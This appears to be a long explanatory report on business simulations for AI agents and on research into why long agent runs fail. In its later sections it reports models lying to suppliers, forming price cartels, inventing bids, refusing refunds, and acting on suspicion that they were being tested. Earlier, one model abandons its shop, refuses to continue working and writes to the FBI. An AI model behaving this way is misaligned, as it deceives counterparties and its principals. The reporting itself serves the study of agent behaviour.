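Nobody can rerun the Stockholm café's first month with a different model in charge, because the customers and staff would not do the same things again. In a simulation, a program plays the suppliers and customers, so every model starts from the same position and a tester can repeat the run as often as the budget allows. According to AI Engineer (2026), a conference where Petersson spoke, he and his co-founder set out in 2024 to test whether a model could keep a business going. They chose a vending machine because a whole company seemed too ambitious.

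### How Vending-Bench works

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes a simulation in which the agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for a machine with twelve slots. It searches the web for wholesalers and emails them. If the address belongs to a real wholesaler, another language model writes the reply, using facts about that business from the web. To order, the agent has to specify the products, quantities, delivery address and an account number. The goods reach its storage a few days later.

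The main agent instructs a second agent to do physical work such as filling the machine, collecting the cash and changing prices. Each action moves the clock forward by five minutes to five hours. The main agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can save unlimited notes.

A formula replaces the customers. For each product, a language model picks a reference price, the usual daily sales at that price, and an elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. Backlund and Petersson describe the calculation in words. The simplest equation that fits their description is:

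sales = base sales × (1 − elasticity × (price − reference price) / reference price) × weekday × month × weather × variety

The last four terms are multipliers. The variety multiplier rewards a good range of products and cuts sales by up to half if there are too many. The program then adds random noise, rounds the result and caps it at the number of items in the machine.

A hypothetical can of soda has a reference price of $2, base sales of six a day and an elasticity of 1.5. If the agent charges $2.50, or 25% more, the price term is 1 − 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, and average sales fall to 3.75 cans a day. If each can costs $1, the agent's daily profit drops from $6.00 to $5.63.

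A run ends after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which is the sum of its cash, any cash still in the machine, and unsold stock valued at the wholesale price.

### Why the spread matters

| | Mean net worth | Worst run | Mean units sold | Fewest units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 0 |
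| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 0 |
| One person, one run | $844 | $844 | 344 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 | 65 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 89 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 104 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 108 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 118 | 118 |

Backlund and Petersson report five runs per model, although Gemini 2.0 Pro's results appear to come from only one, since its mean and minimum are identical. The human baseline comes from one person who had never seen the task and played for five hours.

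Sonnet's average of $2,218 was more than two and a half times the person's, but in two of its five runs it didn't increase its net worth. The other three runs must have averaged at least $3,370, so the overall average isn't typical of either the good runs or the bad ones. o3-mini, a reasoning model, made money in four of its five runs but averaged less than half as much as Sonnet, which wasn't trained as a reasoning model.

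A model's best run shows what it can do, but a shop owner gets only one run. Sonnet succeeded in three of five runs, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 15% to 95% on a standard confidence interval. The human player thought bankruptcy would be very unlikely however often they played. That's plausible, but a single run can't confirm it.

Sonnet's best run was also less impressive than its score suggests. It tracked daily sales and identified that they were higher at weekends, which the person had missed. But when the machine ran low, it ordered new products instead of refilling from storage, so much of its wealth was unsold stock. Nine of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini, including this one, ended with no more than the original $500 in cash.

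### How one shop collapsed

Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. Sonnet ordered stock and received an email with an expected delivery date. On the morning of that day, it assumed the goods had arrived and told its helper to fill the machine, although the delivery could still come in the afternoon. The helper reported an error because the goods weren't in storage. Sonnet could have solved the problem by waiting a few hours.

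The agent concluded that the system had failed. It also got the bankruptcy rule wrong, treating ten days without a sale as enough for the business to fail. It searched for emergency contacts, wrote to an executive team that didn't exist, and announced that it was closing the business.

The simulation kept charging the $2 daily fee, as the rules required. Sonnet acted as if the business no longer existed, treating the fee as theft and writing to the FBI's cybercrime division. When the program prompted it to continue, it replied that the business was dead and that this was now a matter for law enforcement. It was still refusing to work when the run ended hundreds of messages later.

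This is context poisoning, and each false belief supported the next. A system failure seemed to justify closing the shop, and a fee charged to a closed shop looked like a crime. Most of the other collapses began with the same misread delivery date. In o3-mini's worst run, the model eventually wrote sentences about advancing to the next day instead of calling the tool that did so, and continued for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier with legal destruction at one second's notice over goods that had arrived since it last checked. Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave up, but much later it began telling a story about itself in which it checked its inbox. It noticed that the delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to restock, tried again and made some sales.

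Many models misread the same ambiguous email, so part of the variation between runs reflects a quirk of the simulation. A clearer delivery notice might have prevented several of these failures, though a capable shopkeeper would also have checked the storeroom again before contacting the FBI.

None of this affects the score much, because an agent that abandons its shop loses only $2 a day. Sonnet's worst run still ended with $476, more than Haiku's average.

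### Was a full context window to blame?

Backlund and Petersson compared the average day each of nine models filled its context window with the average day its sales stopped. The correlation was only 0.167. Sonnet's sales continued for 51 days after its window was full. They concluded that the breakdowns "do not stem from memory limits".

The numbers don't support such a firm conclusion. Gemini 2.0 Pro, which seems to have had only one run, stopped selling on day 25, long before its window filled on day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81. That correlation could arise even if full windows don't cause collapses, because a model that writes less each day fills its window later and also fits more days into 2,000 messages.

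Seven of the nine models stopped selling only after their context windows had filled and begun to drop old messages, so forgetting could have contributed. But GPT-4o mini did worse with larger windows than with smaller ones when Backlund and Petersson tested both. The results are evidence against the idea that models fail simply because the text keeps growing, since it stops growing once the window is full.

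### A harder year, and higher scores

Andon Labs drew on its real machines when it designed *Vending-Bench 2*, which keeps the $500 and the daily fee but runs for a full simulated year, or 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may now quote absurd prices, switch the goods, deliver late or go out of business, and customers can write to demand refunds. The agent gets better tools for notes and reminders. Its score is its final bank balance, so hoarding stock no longer helps.

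Some models handled the new suppliers poorly. GPT-5.1 paid one before it had a specification for the order, and the supplier turned out to have closed, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. GPT-5.1 also paid $2.40 for a can of soda.

Scores have risen quickly since then. Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, averaged just under $5,500, and Claude Opus 4.6 just over $8,000 in February 2026. By September GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had reached $15,515, or 31 times its starting money. Andon Labs finds that the best models work at a steady rate all year and get good prices from suppliers. In the first version, every model did much less each day after about day 120. This is good evidence that the strongest models have improved at sustained work, even though the scores of the two versions aren't comparable.

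Improvement has been uneven. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that xAI's Grok 4.3 averaged $35, while Grok 4.7 made $10,537. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 made less than its predecessor, Opus 5. Price doesn't reliably predict earnings either, since a simulated year costs $810 in fees with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, which averaged $14,428.

More reasoning didn't reliably improve results. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 did worse than Opus 4.7 at every level of reasoning effort, and changing the level made little difference. Opus 4.8 did much better when testers turned its reasoning down from the maximum. Fable 5 reportedly finished Pokémon FireRed from the screen alone, so success at one long task doesn't guarantee success at another.

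Near the top of the table, results vary too much between runs to show whether Opus 5 or Opus 4.7 is better. Over five runs each, Opus 5 averaged $11,182 (± $2,094) and Opus 4.7 averaged $10,937 (± $1,181), a gap of $245. Astra's lead over both is large enough that it probably reflects a real difference.

People may still be far ahead. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000, about four times Astra's result. The estimate would be more convincing if a few experienced shopkeepers had played the full year.

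### Lies and price agreements

In the Arena, a competitive version, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and undercut each other's prices, and each is scored separately. Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel there and raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also steered rivals towards expensive suppliers, later denied doing so, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to competitors that had run short.

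Andon Labs has since read the reasoning, notes and emails of newer models for signs of misconduct.

| Model | Mean balance, playing alone | Reported conduct, alone or in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods nobody had charged it for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games, invented supplier bids |
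| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate deliveries, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion about thirty times |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted true prices to suppliers |

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or its reasoning shows deliberate invention, because a model that misremembers a price isn't lying. Some of Opus 5.5's statements clearly meet this definition. In one run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its old distributor's prices. In another, it was paying $1.35 for a soda and asked for a discount, which the supplier refused. It then told a competing supplier that it already paid the lower price it had requested, and the competitor matched that price.

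So a lie can help a model in a single negotiation, at least when another language model plays the supplier, though a real wholesaler might ask to see an invoice. But the results aren't evidence that a model has to cheat to do well over a year. Astra earned the most without lying, while Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing in five Arena games and finished behind both of its competitors.

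Fable 5 also colluded more than Opus 4.8 in other business simulations that Andon Labs runs internally, forming cartels in 9 of 12 runs compared with 4 of 12. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. Fable 5 sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but the share of its emails about coordinating prices was also more than double Opus 4.8's.

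### Did the models know it was a simulation?

Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Opus 4.8 turned down an offer to collude because it was risky and probably against the rules. The older Sonnet 4.5 had refused on the grounds that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains.

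One defence of these models is that lying to a program harms nobody, much as bluffing in a card game isn't fraud. Andon Labs also tells the agent that it will be judged "solely" on its bank balance, which encourages aggressive tactics. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) warns that the result doesn't prove Opus 5 would behave this way in a live business.

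Fable 5 did not treat everything in the simulation as harmless, which weakens the defence. It refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. The company speculates that the model avoids misconduct that is easy to detect rather than misconduct that does the most harm. Mona also deceived people outside a simulation, impersonating staff in emails to real officials, but it ran on a different model and harness, so its conduct can't show what Fable 5 would do there. A direct test would give the same model the same shop and history, tell it that the suppliers are simulated in half the runs and real in the other half, and compare the number of lies.

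Knowing about the test can also make a model worse at it. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the Vending-Bench paper, including the price elasticity, reference price and base sales behind each product. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were exam questions. It was partly right, but it placed orders too small to get wholesale prices, bargained weakly and came twelfth.

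Contamination normally raises a score. Here the model recalled the rules of the test but didn't use them well, and it may have become too cautious to order in bulk. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 had also done poorly before it, so the low score could have other causes. Either way, Andon Labs will find it harder to learn how a model behaves in business if the model suspects throughout the simulated year that it is being tested.

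### Twenty machines against a simple rule

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a different set of skills. One agent starts with 40,000 yuan and manages 20 vending machines in factories, on campuses and at other sites for 180 simulated days. It chooses from 1,372 products, and orders take about three days to reach a shared warehouse. Each visit to fill a machine costs 35 yuan, and stock expires.

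They derived each product's popularity from the sales records of 99 real machines. In simplified notation, a product's pull on customers is

attraction = popularity × √(share of the machine that is full) × min(1, units on the shelf / 5) × (price / reference price)^(−elasticity) × weather and holidays

With an elasticity of 3, a price 10% above the reference cuts a product's attraction by a quarter. A product with two units left has 40% of its normal attraction, and a half-full machine lowers every product's attraction by 29%. An agent that lets its stock run down therefore loses sales before the shelves are empty.

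When Shi and colleagues replayed eight weeks of real stock through the simulator, total sales came within 0.7% of the true figure, but weekly sales at individual machines were much less accurate. They assumed how customers would respond to prices instead of measuring it, so the benchmark is a better test of stocking than of pricing.

They also wrote a conventional program that runs the machines by fixed rules based on the newsvendor formula, which balances the profit lost when stock runs out against the cost of leftovers. For example, if a shop buys a bun for 15 kronor and sells it for 40, each missed sale loses 25 kronor in profit and each leftover bun loses 15. The shop should stock enough to meet demand on 25 / (25 + 15) of days, or about 63%.

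| | Final assets (thousand yuan) | Standard deviation over three runs | Stock wasted | Yuan gained per dollar spent on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 34 | 0.60% | 1,117 |
| Rule-based program | 211 | – | 0.17% | – |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 17 | 0.27% | 7,023 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 27 | 1.85% | 31,010 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 11 | 0.16% | 3,235 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 42 | 0.60% | 1,920 |

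All 15 runs by language models made money, which would have been remarkable in early 2025. But only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program, and it did so in all three of its runs. The other models seem to have a steady shortfall in skill, since their weak averages don't come from a few disastrous runs. In the first Vending-Bench, by contrast, models collapsed suddenly.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted the least stock, but its machines were completely empty on a quarter of all machine-days, often while suitable products sat in the warehouse. Mona made much the same mistake when it stopped ordering pastries to avoid throwing them away. DeepSeek rarely let a machine run empty but paid for too many visits. It once sent someone to add four items to a machine a day after the last visit, although the machine had earned only 5 yuan since.

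Kimi K3 lost track of its stock. On day 170 it tried to send goods to seven sites, and the simulator rejected all 49 instructions because the warehouse didn't have enough of those products. In another run it ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times in about a month. One of those products hadn't sold at all in that period, and Kimi K3 already had 2,158 units of it.

### Learning from experience

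The agents in AutoVend could record lessons in a notebook, but there is little sign that they became better managers. Shi and colleagues found that daily growth in assets was lower in a month near the end than in roughly the second month in 13 of the 15 runs. Some agents did improve at pricing or at avoiding waste. DeepSeek earned more gross profit in the later period, but it spent most of the gain on storage and visits.

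The decline doesn't prove that the agents failed to learn. The weather and holidays differed between the two periods, and an agent that has already stocked its best sites has less room to grow. Rerunning the later month with the agent's notebook erased would show whether its notes had helped.

On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four sites when the warehouse had only three left. The simulator rejected the requests, and GLM sent the three units to one site. Five days later it made the same four impossible requests and corrected them in the same way. It could recover from the error within minutes but didn't adopt a rule to prevent it, such as checking the stock before each delivery.

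### What the simulations leave out

Shi and colleagues mention several other retail simulations from 2026, including RetailBench, which simulates a supermarket, and E-Commerce Bench, which simulates up to four online stores. These simulations add new constraints on stock and cash, but they don't include people like those who caused so much trouble in the real shops.

In Vending-Bench and AutoVend, most customers are simulated only as a number of purchases. A customer in Vending-Bench 2 can demand a refund by email, but nobody spends hours wearing the agent down, as Katherine Long did at The Wall Street Journal. Simulated staff are never late and never ask for a day off, so these tests can't show whether an agent would forget its own attendance policy, as Luna did.

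In both demand models, customers who find a machine empty are also just as likely to return the next day as those who find it stocked, whereas some visitors to the Stockholm café said they would never come back. A simulation that ignores this effect will underestimate the long-term cost of letting shelves go empty, which is still one of the most common mistakes agents make.

A developer could add all these features, but would then have to decide how persistent a trickster should be or how many customers leave for good. Petersson's approach, according to AI Engineer, is to turn the records of Andon Labs' real shops into repeatable tests. The records supply real tricks and complaints, and several models can be tested on the same difficult situations. But once a model answers differently from the original agent, the recording no longer shows how the customer would have replied, and someone still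 has to guess.

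## Experiments on why long runs go wrong

Repeating a simulated year shows how often an agent fails, but not why. To find a cause, an experimenter has to change one thing, such as a line in the agent's history, and keep everything else the same. Researchers have begun to do this, mostly with tasks far simpler than running a shop and often with models much smaller than those on the livestreams.

### The arithmetic of error and recovery

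The usual explanation for failures in long tasks is that small errors accumulate. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right would complete 1,000 steps without a mistake about 37% of the time.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for task length. A model that gets each step right with probability p has a 50% chance of completing a task of ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps, which is 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step therefore makes the feasible task ten times longer, but would barely show on a short test.

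The formula assumes that one mistake ruins the task, which isn't true in Pokémon. Claude Opus 4.5 played for 230,000 steps, and an agent with 99.9% accuracy per step would have about one chance in 10^100 of getting that far without an error. Opus 4.5 made errors constantly but still reached the last cave because it recovered from most of them.

A model with two states, working and stuck, describes such a run better. The model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. At each step, a working agent gets stuck with probability q, and a stuck agent gets free with probability r. In the long run, the agent gets stuck as often as it gets free. If s is the share of time it spends stuck, then (1 − s) × q = s × r, which gives s = q / (q + r).

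Suppose an agent gets stuck once in every 1,000 working steps, so q = 0.001. If r = 0.01, it stays stuck for 100 steps on average and spends 9% of its time stuck. If r = 0.0001, it stays stuck for 10,000 steps on average and spends 91% of its time stuck. The two agents make mistakes equally often, so pⁿ is the same for both. Halving q for the second agent would only reduce its stuck time to 83%.

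The model's weakest assumption is that r stays the same however long the agent has been stuck. If failed attempts fill the agent's history and make further failures more likely, r will fall over time.

### What a half-life can't show

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, tried to use success rates alone to learn something about recovery. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) uses data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, counted as the time a skilled person needs. Success rates fell as tasks got longer, roughly as if an agent had a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work. An agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If it completes half of all one-hour tasks, it should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

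The theory predicts that the task length for 80% success is 0.32 times the length for 50% success. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which is close given the noisy data. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. People's success rates fell more slowly on long tasks, perhaps because they corrected more of their mistakes.

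Ord withdrew the idea of a constant failure rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Another analyst, Gus Hamilton, had fitted a more flexible curve, whose parameter k is 1 if the failure rate is constant and lower if it falls during a task. The value of k was below 1 for every agent, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people, so agents apparently became less likely to fail the further they got.

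But METR's short and long tasks are different, which can produce the same curve even if an agent's failure rate never falls during a task. If half of all tasks carried a 1% chance of failure per minute and the other half 10%, the agent would complete 63% of ten-minute tasks, 47% of twenty-minute tasks and 34% of forty-minute tasks. A single constant rate that matched the ten-minute figure would give 39% at twenty minutes and 15% at forty. The overall rate seems to fall only because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier half. Ord warned of this in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that no curve of the usual shapes can rule out a failure rate that rises within each task.

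Zhao learns more by using repeated runs of the same task. If the rate of failure is constant, an agent should succeed in both of two runs at a 30-minute task as often as it succeeds in a single run at a 60-minute task of the same kind. If two successes are more common than that, the average rate of failure isn't constant or falling. In METR's older data, all five of the strongest models showed this pattern when Zhao compared runs from different batches. In the newer data three of five did, but none of ten did when Zhao used all pairs of runs and only the tasks that METR had timed people doing.

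Even a clear result could mean either that agents fail more as a task goes on or that long tasks are harder for agents than their length suggests. Zhao concludes that somebody needs to observe the same task at several lengths. Until then, the half-life is a useful rule for estimating success rates but poor evidence about recovery.

### Experiments that change what the model reads

Experimenters can test explanations more directly by editing a model's context and watching what it does next.

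| Proposed cause | Best evidence | Did reasoning help? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's earlier errors cause new ones | Experiments with edited histories | Yes, in one model family |
| A false value persists once recorded | Experiment on one small model | Unknown |
| A recorded failure invites repetition | Experiments on very small models | Unknown |
| Summaries lose or distort the agent's situation | Comparisons of different contexts | Unknown |
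| Very long histories encourage repetition | Observation of one Pokémon agent | Not enough to prevent it |
| "Panic" makes the agent reason badly | Observation of one Pokémon agent | Not enough to prevent it |

Sinha and colleagues built a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. Each model got a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with numbers. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But when they had to answer without reasoning, even the best of the ordinary-sized models, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns.

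To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with made-up histories that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors rose, so length alone didn't explain the decline. Models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, which suggests that length wasn't a problem for them, at least over 100 short turns. But they too got worse when the history contained errors.

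This is causal evidence because the experimenters chose the errors. They argue that training teaches a model to continue text plausibly, so the plausible continuation of a page of wrong sums is another wrong sum. They also report the effect on more realistic agent benchmarks, including a simulated online shop.

Reasoning stopped earlier mistakes from lowering later accuracy in the models tested. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Telling non-reasoning models to check their work did not fully fix the problem.

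It's less clear that this would help an agent on a long run. The reasoning models didn't refer back to their earlier answers, and didn't need to, because all their input was still in the context and they could recalculate the total from it. An agent whose harness has deleted the first 10,000 steps can't do that, so it has to trust its notes or go back and look.

Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers, while R1, the reasoning model built on V3, managed over 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached only 120. But skill at long sums is a poor guide to success in an open-ended run, since Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue with its harness while Sonnet 4 was stuck on three badges with a different one.

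### A wrong number that nobody corrects

The closest thing to a controlled test of context poisoning is a bookkeeping task in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026). Qwen3-8B processed 400 records one at a time with reasoning switched off. For each record, it wrote a running count, copied a code and added two numbers. If it had seen the code before, it had to say so instead.

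Without interference, the model never miscounted in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one of the model's answers after step 100 so that the count was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the false number, and its count was still ten too high when Serval checked 16 to 20 steps later. When a program put the true count before each new record, the model returned to the true count in all 20 runs, usually within a step.

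That fits what happened on the livestreams, where one wrong line in Claude's notes could set it back by days. It also supports the use of harnesses that read facts such as the player's position from the game and resend them at every step. This remedy only works for facts that a program can look up, so it could not have shown Claude that items on the floor were worth picking up.

Extra text also caused errors. A block of irrelevant prose before each record made the model miscount in all 20 runs, though it still added the two numbers about as well as before. When Serval instead listed the codes already seen, the model made fewer mistakes about repeated codes but lost count in every run. Notes that help with one part of a task can therefore disrupt an unrelated part.

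Another of Serval's results resembles an agent that refuses to explore. The model wrongly claimed to have already seen a new code in 1 of 3,860 cases in the first half of the runs and in 39 of 3,740 in the second half. Later in the runs, the history was longer and contained more codes that the model could confuse with the new one, and the experiment can't separate these two effects. All of these results come from one small model, so the effects may be much weaker in the models that played Pokémon.

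### Why an agent repeats what just failed

A harness normally records a failed action and its error message in the history, on the assumption that the model will learn from them. Gumaan (2026) tested this assumption in *Feedback That Backfires*, using six small models and simulated office tools such as a calendar and a contact list. Each model chose among four actions, one of which was bound to fail. On average, the models gave that action a probability of 6% before the attempt and 54% after reading that it had failed.

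Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement to separate the effect of the words from that of their meaning. The probability of repetition rose nearly as much. About 83% of the effect came from having the action's wording in the context. The models seem to have copied that wording, and the error message was not enough to prevent it.

Telling the models not to repeat failed actions did not change this. Replacing the exact command with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect. Deleting the failure and letting the model try again led to the most repetition, because the model was back in the situation that had produced the mistake and made it again.

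This seems to contradict Sinha and colleagues' finding that removing the history helps, but their models faced a new word at every turn, while Gumaan's faced the same decision twice. An agent at a locked door also faces a repeated decision. If its harness erases the record of trying the door, the agent will probably try it again.

The largest of these models had 1.7 billion parameters, and the effect weakened with size within each family. Gumaan declines to predict the size at which it would disappear, because the estimate changes by a factor of four depending on which model is left out. The experiment establishes a cause of short loops in small models, but it doesn't show that Claude circled Mt. Moon for the same reason, particularly since Claude often varied its actions and repeated only the plan behind them.

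### What a summary leaves behind

Long runs depend on summaries, so several groups have tested how summarising affects an agent's next action. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that stops an agent at a decision point and gives it one of three contexts: the summary it actually had, the most recent text cut to the same size, or the full history. The experimenters sampled 24 possible next actions for each context without carrying any out. Agents with the summary were more likely to keep working after the task was finished. It seems that a summary can preserve the facts and still leave the agent unsure whether it is done.

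The instructions for writing summaries may add to the problem. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveys 29 such prompts from widely used agent systems, and most of them ask for decisions and next steps as well as facts. Afterwards the agent can't tell plans the summariser made up, such as "Find the ferry ticket", from information that came from the environment, such as "the guard said the gate opens at the evening bell". The paper proposes checking each line against the history and deleting unsupported lines before the agent sees them.

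*T1* (2026), which describes training an agent to use a computer's command line, reports a faulty setting that made 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary of the agent's history fail. The agent kept only a short fragment of that history. It repeated work it had finished, and its average attempt at a task grew from 22 turns to 30. The agent was also in training at the time, so the lost memory may not account for the whole increase.

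*REMORY* (2026) provides cleaner evidence by testing two models with and without an extra memory network that stores what the summary leaves out. With the network, both models made fewer tool errors and repeated fewer fetches of results they already had, on a web-research benchmark and a command-line one. So losing information does cause some repetition. *CompactionRL* (2026) trains the model to write summaries and then continue from them. That looks more promising than training reasoning alone, which can't make up for a bad summary.

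A fair test of such methods has to start from runs that were going well, because otherwise a failure caused by a bad plan could be blamed on the summary. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) takes runs that succeeded, summarises the history partway through, and checks whether the agent can still finish.

### What Google saw in Gemini's Pokémon run

Besides the repetition in histories beyond 100,000 tokens, *Gemini 2.5* describes two faults in the agent that played Pokémon Blue. Context poisoning affected the agent's goals and summaries and kept it pursuing things it could not achieve. The agent also showed what Google's developers call panic. When its Pokémon were in poor health, its reasoning kept returning to the need to heal or escape, and it sometimes failed to use its pathfinder.

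All three observations come from watching runs, where a longer history also contains more failed actions, so the repetition could be due to the length or the contents. Sinha and colleagues separated the two, but over 100 short turns, and Serval's longest context was about 24,000 tokens. Neither experiment provides much evidence about a history of 100,000 tokens.

The evidence for context poisoning is stronger, because Serval deliberately produced a simple version of it. The harness may also have made the poisoning harder to correct. According to the description quoted in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), the copy of Gemini that criticised the agent's play read the same context as the agent. It could detect a contradiction in that context, but had little basis for detecting a false claim that was consistent with everything else there.

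Panic is the least certain of the three. The word describes the agent's text and doesn't imply that the model was afraid. Low health makes the game harder and the text more urgent, so the agent might have played badly anyway. An experimenter could test this by deleting the urgent sentences from the saved history, leaving the health unchanged, and checking whether the agent uses its pathfinder.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model, so reasoning didn't prevent any of these problems, though it may have made them rarer.

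### Whether reasoning helps agents recover

Reasoning can also cause loops. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports tests of several open models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. With the randomness in its output turned down, every model sometimes repeated the same passage at least 20 times. Smaller models looped more often, as did models trained to imitate a larger one. Looping was generally more common on harder problems.

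*Circular Reasoning* (2026) adds that a model's ideas start to repeat before its wording does. If that also holds for agents, a harness that checks for repeated text will detect a loop late, or miss it if the agent keeps rewording the same plan.

Teaching models by example to recover from mistakes has also proved difficult. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), researchers inserted artificial mistakes into worked solutions and trained models on the corrections. The models learned to fix the artificial mistakes but not their own. Reinforcement learning may work better because it lets models practice on their own mistakes, and this would fit the improvement seen in newer agents.

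The best measurements of recovery come from *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded attempts at tasks in web browsers and office software. The agents recovered without help from 55% of errors in one set of tasks and 33% in the other. Recovery typically took two or three steps, but the slowest took 78.

On tasks where all the models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 44% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64%. Sonnet 4.5 also made about half as many errors per attempt. Uncorrected errors therefore fell from roughly one per attempt to one in every three attempts. In the two-state model, q fell and r rose. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) had already reported a similar impression from roughly 60 failed runs, in which a newer model seemed to adapt to its mistakes more and repeat failed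 actions less than an early GPT-4.

The comparison doesn't show that reasoning caused the improvement. Both Claude models can reason before they act, and Anthropic changed much else between them. The direct test would be to run one model on the same tasks with reasoning on and off, and count how often it recovers in each case.

Some of Duan and colleagues' other figures are also easy to over-interpret. Agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type, but only 48% of errors of a different type. They may have learned from the first recovery, or that type of error may be easy to recover from. Agents that corrected all their errors finished 60% of tasks. Those that corrected only some finished 18%, no better than the 21% for agents that corrected none, so on these tasks one uncorrected error was often enough to make an agent fail.

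The tasks were also short, and an error counted as permanent if the attempt ended before the agent fixed it. A median of two steps is therefore weak evidence about an agent that has been stuck for 10,000. However, Duan and colleagues found that a program could often predict, from the few steps before an error, whether the agent would recover. It identified between 59% and 75% of the lasting errors, depending on the model. A harness could use such warnings to intervene early, but the researchers haven't yet tested whether that would help.

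## What these runs reveal that benchmark scores do not

Claude Opus 4.5's results on software tasks and in Pokémon Red would each have been a poor guide to the other. METR's January 2026 table gives the model a 50% time horizon of 320 minutes, meaning it succeeds about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person that long. METR later corrected its method, which lowered its figures for recent models by up to a fifth. That same winter, Opus 4.5 spent weeks in Silph Co., a single office building in Pokémon Red, repeatedly walking past the key it needed.

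### A five-hour horizon and weeks in one building

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks the model can do, so the model itself may take much more or much less than 320 minutes. As in most benchmarks, failing one task has no effect on the next.

Pokémon Red takes players about 26 hours on average, nearly five times Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon on METR's software tasks. By the half-life rule, which halves the success rate for every additional 320 minutes of task length, Opus 4.5 would finish a 26-hour software task about 3% of the time (0.5^(1,560/320)). The rule is crude and METR's tasks weren't games, but the horizon gave no reason to expect a quick win at Pokémon.

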